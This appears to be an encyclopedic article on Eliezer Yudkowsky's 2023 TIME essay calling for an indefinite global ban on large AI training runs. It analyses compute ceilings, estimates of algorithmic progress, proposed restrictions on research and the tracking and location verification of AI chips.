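# The 2023 Call to Track All GPUs and Enforce a Ban on Large AI Training Runs by Force

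## What the TIME essay demanded and why it appeared in March 2023

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, published in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training large AI systems. He wanted governments to close the biggest AI computing facilities, track the chips used in them, and be ready to bomb any such facility built by a country outside the agreement. He thought milder measures would not be enough because he expected AI much smarter than humans, if built with anything like the methods of 2023, to kill everyone on Earth.

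TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the essay under another title, "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". The title refers to the letter Yudkowsky was answering, which asked for much less than he did.

### The pause letter

In November 2022 OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Google, Microsoft and other firms hurried to release their own AI products, as Bhaimiya recounted in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*. In February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hoped that the company's new Bing search engine would force Google to respond, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable than the model behind ChatGPT and did well on standardized exams meant for people.

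The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, though Yudkowsky, writing on the 29th, described it as published that day. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

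Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the 1,125 people who had signed the letter when Bhaimiya wrote about it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in AI and the founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila, had also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,800.

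Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He respected those who did and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He would have backed the pause if anyone had a plan for survival that needed only six months, but he knew of no such plan.

### Yudkowsky and his premises

Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. In 2023 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, devoted to that problem. He had also influenced the companies he wanted to stop. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quoted a recent tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with drawing many people into work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as a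 human across most intellectual tasks). Altman also credited him with helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and suggested that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Bhaimiya reported that another journalist took the remark as a jab at Yudkowsky for speeding up the technology he was warning about.

By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) describes how he announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put the chance of human survival at zero. Because he did not think anyone could build AGI safely, he began telling the public that it should not be built. He started with an interview on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023, and was surprised when the hosts listened. Friends then told him that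 when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to reply that perhaps nobody should build AGI. In the essay he calls this reaction simpler and saner than any he had met in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry.

Yudkowsky's case in TIME rests on a few premises, which he states more than he argues for. Developers produce a modern AI by a long automatic calculation rather than writing it line by line, and the result consists of what he calls "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". No one knows how to make such a system care about people. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at essentially all mental tasks, would kill people even if it were only indifferent to them, because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of. Yudkowsky adds that an AI on the internet could start building things in the physical world,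 since some laboratories will already make proteins to order from a DNA sequence sent by email.

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would survive a failure to make superintelligence safe, so the first attempt had to work. More than sixty years passed between the first studies of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superintelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long", or thirty years or more. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone.

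Yudkowsky's last premise is that many researchers at the AI laboratories expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would go on if they quit. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each person does what makes sense individually but together they produce a result that none of them wants. For this reason, he calls on governments instead of appealing to engineers' consciences.

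A reader can accept part of this argument and still balk at the conclusion. Many people who worry about AI think a catastrophe is possible, or even fairly likely, but not close to certain. The harm Yudkowsky was willing to accept to prevent one is much harder to justify if the risk is ten per cent than if it is ninety-nine.

### Chips, training runs and data centers

Nearly everything Yudkowsky demanded concerns hardware. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first sold GPUs to draw images in video games, and the same design turned out to suit AI. Millions of home computers contain one, but the GPUs that companies use for large AI systems are far more powerful and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. They sit in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with the power and cooling to run them. A GPU cluster is a large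 number of these chips wired together to work on a single job.

Yudkowsky was concerned about training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data. A language model such as GPT-4 is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, computers take a passage of text, use the numbers to calculate a guess at the next word, measure how far off the guess was, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for training, but with enough users inference also requires whole data centers.

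Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of words, or more exactly word fragments, in the training text. For each fragment, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the guess and about four more to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so:

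6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a chip sold in 2023 for training AI models, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a cluster of a thousand would need about nine days. The most powerful models are therefore trained on large clusters, which someone who wants to stop those models might target. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

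### The demands

Yudkowsky's first demand is a moratorium on new large training runs, which "needs to be indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or armed forces. Both conditions follow from his premises that safety will take decades, which makes a fixed term useless, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it or where. He thought the United States might go first, in which case China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

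He did consider one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Training could not include internet text and would have to stop before the AI began to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it complicated matters at all. He chose biology because biotechnology is one way to enhance human intelligence, though the essay does not make this clear. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believe that humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to solve alignment. They would have people enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter humans who result.

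The essay next demands that governments shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. It also calls for a compute ceiling, a legal maximum on the computing power anyone may use to train one AI system. Governments should lower this ceiling over the years, since better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. Countries should immediately make agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and they should "track all GPUs sold."

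Some of this was less radical than it sounded. The pause letter had already called for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, and it quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast their computing grew. Yudkowsky went further by proposing a permanent limit that would be lowered over time, apply to everyone and be backed by military force.

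The rest of the list describes that backing. If intelligence services find that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, he wrote in TIME, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and say so openly in their diplomacy. The nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of such an exchange if that is what it takes to make large training runs less likely. Two days later he added that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the country under attack, and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. He also wanted no talk of national rivalry, and called anyone who spoke of an arms race a fool.

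In its list of publications, MIRI describes the essay in one line as an argument for an international ban on "frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable systems. This is accurate, but it leaves out the part most people remember, which is the call to enforce the ban by force.

Copies of the essay differ in one sentence. Readers who pasted the passage into online forums when the essay came out quoted it as "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Data Center Dynamics and the technology site Futurism quoted a shorter version, "No exceptions for governments and militaries", which also appears in the full copy that includes Yudkowsky's later notes. TIME may have trimmed the sentence after publication, but this is a guess, since neither the magazine nor Yudkowsky seems to have announced a change. The difference matters little because an earlier sentence,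 identical in both versions, already rules out all exceptions to the moratorium.

### What Yudkowsky left open

The essay is a magazine article and does not set out its proposals in enough detail for a legislature to vote on. Yudkowsky did not give a figure in FLOP for the ceiling, a timetable for lowering it, or the number of GPUs that makes a cluster large. He named no agency to keep the register of chips and did not mention chips that people already owned. He included no treaty text and no rule for how a country joins. He also did not say who would decide whether the intelligence about a hidden cluster was good enough to act on, or whose aircraft would strike it. He called for the ban to be indefinite but gave no test for when it could end.

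It is also unclear whether people could have kept using ChatGPT under Yudkowsky's moratorium. His stated target is training, and a ban on *new* large training runs suggests that they could. But the clusters he wanted to close can also run finished models for the public, and "Shut it all down" suggests that this use would have ended too.

Yudkowsky's aim partly explains why the essay left out the numbers. In his note of 31 March, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and instead expected "that we all die". He wanted to say what survival would require, which he could do before working out the numbers.

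The numbers matter a great deal, however, if the proposal is treated as a policy. A ceiling at the level of GPT-3 would mainly bind organizations that can pay for a cluster of about a thousand chips, and there are not very many of those to monitor. If the ceiling were a thousand times lower, one H100 could exceed it in nine days, so regulators would have to track nearly all GPUs.

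## A ceiling on training compute that falls every year

Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a superintelligence, but a law that forbade one would be hard to enforce, because developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. Regulators need something they can measure before a training run begins. A model's abilities depend on its training methods, data and computation. People can copy methods and data without anyone noticing, but computation requires chips, which only a few companies can make. A run on thousands of chips also needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

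Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training is also easier to restrict than use. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. Governments can stop training by watching large data centers. To stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists, they would have to watch small clusters all over the world.

A regulator can check a run against the ceiling by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A thousand H100s, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. In the scheme Barnett describes, governments would gather all clusters above a certain size in monitored data centers and verify that nobody used them for a forbidden run. Companies could keep running existing models, so the monitors would have to tell training from inference,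 preferably without seeing a company's secrets. The methods for this are still at an early stage. If states did not trust these methods, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one run. Developers often take an existing model and train it further, or use one model to write training text for another. If the computing power for each stage were counted separately, a developer could split a forbidden run into several permitted ones. Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on the computing power used in "training an AI system", which suggests adding up all the stages, though he did not discuss the point.

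### How fast training gets cheaper

Yudkowsky would lower the ceiling over time to keep up with algorithmic progress, the discovery of ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If this progress continues, a company in a monitored data center could eventually build a dangerous model without exceeding a fixed ceiling. Later, someone could build one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the ceiling would make both projects illegal, but inspectors would still not see the small cluster.

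Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that uses a model's number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on to predict its error in guessing text. Then they estimated how much the parameters and text needed to get the same error fell each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists their estimate alongside two similar ones, a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues worked out from falling prices.

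Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher arrived at the high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and drew a line through them to estimate the yearly fall in the compute needed. The estimates ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, with a median of 16. The mean, weighted towards the levels he trusted more, was 57, which he rounded to 60. After considering other studies, he settled on 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

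Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that a method with such a wide spread of results could not be reliable. He also suspected that the result was largely due to two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got a mean of 44 and the same median of 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low.

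Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it on benchmarks, using roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a fortyfold reduction in compute per year, but the estimate rests on only two models, which Scher chose for their efficiency.

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what the researchers counted. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect the later stages of training, which have improved quickly. Some of his newer models use more computation on each answer, so part of the computation that developers saved in training is needed later to run the model. Scher also measured how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, which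 they can do partly by training on text that the stronger model has written.

The high rates apply to abilities that some model already has. If governments banned large runs before anyone had built a dangerous model, there would be no such model to learn from, so one of the lower rates is probably the better guide.

In 2026 Ho returned to the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, the research group where he works. His best guess was now that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and he warned that this estimate might easily change. He found it hard to believe that new algorithms alone could explain such a fast rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look very different in design, yet at tenfold a year the later model would be about a million times more efficient.

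Better data probably explains part of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The companies' own data and methods may well have improved faster, and the experiment covered only pretraining.

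Other gains depend on the size of the run. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Under a low ceiling, developers would miss the larger gains, so progress might be slower than these estimates suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods hold back progress when computing power stays fixed, but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their own progress.

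The studies above use data that end in 2025, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which is their average error in predicting text, in this case the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so the faster fall doesn't reflect algorithmic progress alone. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once.

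### Four years of a falling ceiling

Suppose that the ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the computation behind GPT-3. MIRI researchers chose the same figure for the ban in a draft agreement of 2025. If training gets three times cheaper every year, the ceiling has to fall at the same rate to keep the same abilities out of reach. After four years it stands at:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁴ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

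A single H100 gets through about that much in a year. Its peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half of the numbers in certain calculations are zero.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a real training run:

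0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

If the ceiling falls sixtyfold a year, it reaches that level in about 13 months. The table shows how long one H100 would take to use up the whole allowance at three rates.

| Years since the start | Ceiling falls 3× a year | Ceiling falls 10× a year | Ceiling falls 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 years | 80 years | 80 years |
| 1 | 27 years | 8 years | 16 months |
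| 2 | 9 years | 10 months | 8 days |
| 3 | 3 years | 29 days | 3 hours |
| 4 | 1 year | 3 days | 3 minutes |

The calculation assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP is just low enough to be safe at the start. If a dangerous model would take a thousand times more compute, governments could keep the ceiling unchanged for about six years at the threefold rate. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, though Scher's forecast covered only one year, and the last rows of the right-hand column are hard to believe.

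A single H100 would also have too little memory. By the usual rules of thumb, a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP suits a model of about ten billion parameters, which takes about 160 gigabytes of memory to train, twice what the chip has. Someone would need at least two chips, or a slower method that keeps part of the model off the chip. Either machine would still fit under a desk, so it would be hardly any easier for a regulator to find.

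Yudkowsky had thirty years or more in mind. Even at the threefold rate, the ceiling would fall in thirty years to about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP, which a phone can do in less than a second. Progress would surely reach a limit before that, but nobody knows where. So a falling ceiling might work for several years, or for one or two if the high estimates are right. To make it work for decades, governments would also have to slow the search for better methods, which Yudkowsky did not ask for in TIME.

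### Restricting research

Researchers at MIRI have since added this demand. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt needs limits on both chips and research. He cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100), or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that much computation in about four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would not restrict this work.

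He expects that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion. At the threefold rate, the ceiling would then take 40 years instead of four to fall to the compute of one H100 running for a year. At the sixtyfold rate it would take about 11 years, which is still much too soon for Yudkowsky. These estimates are probably too long, because many researchers chase the same discoveries and the tenth who carried on would likely make more than a tenth of the progress.

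A secret group would also have trouble with the half of the innovations that required more computing power. Industry engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so the group would eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find. Few people also have the necessary skills. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, with a wide margin of error, and a government that recruited the best of them for a secret program might find it hard to hide their absence.

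Scher lists 28 measures for checking that countries comply with a research ban. He relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to detect secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, software could scan the code and flag forbidden experiments without revealing anything else to inspectors. Inspectors could also check the runs in monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still discover such a method on a few chips, but it could not easily use it on a large monitored cluster without being detected.

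Some of the other measures, such as lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers, are much harder to accept. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A limit on data centers mainly affects a few companies, but a research ban would restrict what people may study and publish, and would outlaw work that a graduate student can do with a few rented chips. Scher points to legal precedents for secrecy. The United States classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, and it can block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. But most weapons designers have worked for governments, whereas much AI research has been public from the start.

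Scher also leaves open what the ban should cover, which is hard to define. Critics of a pause have argued since 2023 that safety work cannot be cleanly separated from work on capabilities. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both less likely to do harm and more useful. A broad ban would therefore stop some of the safety research that the moratorium is meant to allow time for. This would matter a great deal to governments that joined in the hope of a technical solution. Yudkowsky has less reason than most to object, because he does not expect people at their present level of intelligence to find one.

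The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Scher thinks AI systems may be doing much of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement comes into force. A secret project would then need chips but no scientists, so interviews and whistleblowers would be much less useful. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. But they would first have to find those systems, and small models can run on hardware that people have at home.

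### Progress outside the ceiling

Large runs might not always need large data centers. In distributed training, many small clusters in different places work on one model and exchange results over the internet. Barnett worries that each cluster could be small enough to escape monitoring while their combined compute far exceeded the ceiling. He cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their permitted size, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for such operations. A lower permitted size would bring many more owners under inspection, and a competent group might still evade detection by internet providers. Barnett and Scher therefore both mention distributed training as research that governments might restrict.

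Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to this later training and to models that reason at length before they answer.

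Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so a ceiling on total training FLOP can cover it if regulators count it. The ceiling cannot cover the extra computation a finished model uses to answer a hard question. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if longer reasoning made models dangerous. But if such reasoning took a great deal of computing, it might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors were already watching.

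In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies would agree on limits and not go past each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Better training methods lower the loss, just as larger runs do, so the limits would not have to be tightened whenever methods improved, as a ceiling on compute would. But companies use different data and divide text into fragments differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

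A limit on loss would also leave the later stages of training unrestricted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in response but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica's summary of the post, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

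Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, far short of the halt Yudkowsky wanted.

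A ceiling on training does not affect models that already exist. Barnett would let people keep using them because he does not think they are catastrophically dangerous or could substantially help to build a model that is. If a company trained a model of either kind before the ban, it could delete every copy and still have no way to prove this to a rival country. Normal training leaves many copies on different machines, and even the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If the model could do AI research, anyone who kept a copy could use it to look for more efficient training methods, and governments would have to lower the ceiling even faster.

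## Tracking every GPU sold

Governments can enforce a compute ceiling only on chips they know about, so Yudkowsky also wanted them to "track all GPUs sold." Taken literally, this would cover far more chips than a moratorium needs to track and would still miss some important ones.

Nearly every phone and laptop contains a GPU, usually as part of its main processor. Manufacturers sell more than a billion phones a year, along with tens of millions of graphics cards for games. Most of these chips are useless for large training runs, but the best gaming cards could be used for them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, peaks at about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a sixth of the speed of an H100. If chips again reach 40 per cent of their peak, a thousand of these cards would take about six months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 29 days for a thousand H100s. In practice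 the cards would take longer, because they have less than a third of an H100's memory and lack the fast connections that link H100s.

Google trains its models on TPUs, which are chips it designs itself and are not GPUs. For years it rented out the data-center versions but did not sell them, so a register of GPUs sold would have left out one of the world's largest stocks of AI hardware.

Later proposals mostly cover AI chips, meaning processors built for data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, leaves out consumer GPUs and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. The latest text of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, also covers only products "designed or marketed for datacenter use". This exempts gamers, but a company could build a powerful chip and market it as a gaming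 card. A limit based on performance would close that gap, but it would have to fall along with the compute ceiling and would eventually cover gamers' GPUs.

### What a register would record

The Chip Security Act is also the closest thing to a draft of the register. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current user of each. Companies with an export license would have to supply this information and report any credible sign that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

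A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), widens the group that must supply information so that it includes anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. But it weakens the duty to report missing chips by making it something the Secretary "may" include in the final rules. It mentions repair and disposal only when it requires companies that vouch for their own chips to show that they keep secure control of both.

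A register must also follow chips through resale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's (2026) interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers have to infer such totals from detected smuggling, so the true number could be quite different. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts one deal, reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

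A register for a moratorium would need stricter rules than the bill has. Buyer and seller would both have to report a sale before the chip moved. Any loss of chips would have to trigger an investigation, and a scrapped chip would have to stay on the register until an inspector had seen it destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report ten thousand working chips as scrap and keep them.

The register would also have to be very accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If one per cent of the entries were wrong, 200,000 chips could be missing. The register could have no more than about one error in 2,000 entries to rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 chips, and no more than one in 20,000 to rule out a cluster of 1,000.

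### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten divide tracking into following new chips from the factory, finding existing chips, and checking what known chips do. They consider tracking new chips manageable because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging method that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

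With inspectors at these firms, governments could record each chip when it was made and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. They would block transfers to anywhere else and stop production at any factory they could not track. As a last resort, they could stop production everywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If the ceiling fell far enough for cruder chips to matter, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

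Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. The companies they list are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so a handful of governments could start the register on their own. But China is building its own supply chain, and nobody could inspect it or shut it down without Chinese cooperation.

Following chips after they leave the factory takes more effort. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run and accompany the sealed crates to their destination. This is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments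 Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device in a crate can't track the chips once someone unpacks them.

Newer proposals would have the chip help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light allows, so a distant chip can't appear close. The chip also needs a secret key, so that no other machine can answer for it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that such checks could run in software and be fairly cheap. The institute suggests combining them with a central chip registry.

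Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared these timed-signal checks with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS. They judged that only timed signals and in-person inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement because the signals have serious limitations.

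The main limitation for a moratorium is that an owner can disconnect a chip. Regulators would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. This gives investigators a lead for catching smugglers, but it is less useful against a state willing to ignore their questions.

### Finding chips already sold

Tracking new chips would not account for the millions already in use. If tracking worked, governments would need to find those existing chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, any secret stock could not grow and would shrink as chips failed. But algorithmic progress would let its owners do more with the chips they had left.

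Most owners would presumably declare their chips. Investigators can look for undeclared chips by searching for the buildings that house them or by following sales records. Epoch AI has done both using public information. It looked for large data centers in public sources and earlier research, then checked them against building permits, company documents and satellite images. The facilities it found hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. That share is low, but Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites.

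Ownership is easier to trace. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to a specific company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Even so, a million H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes. The limit also excludes chips that known owners might hide, or that a government might take from them and move elsewhere.

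Investigators therefore need to find the buildings as well. Satellites can do this reliably when a data center uses more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A data center of this size can fit on about 2,000 square meters, and its cooling equipment makes it recognizable because few buildings that small have large cooling towers. In one test, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. That is a small sample from a single study, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better.

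The table combines their figures with the time each cluster would need to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of data centers comes from a 2023 estimate that probably misses many sites in China.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible from outside | Data centers with at least this power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
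| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 290 days |

Satellites could not enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP even in its first year, because a cluster too small for them to find reliably could exceed it within a month. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so satellites are suited to a ceiling of about that size. Governments would have to rely mainly on records and informers to enforce a lower one.

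Other search methods have similar limits. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but only of the outside of a building, and a hostile state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity companies could look for customers whose demand stays high and flat day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A container with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

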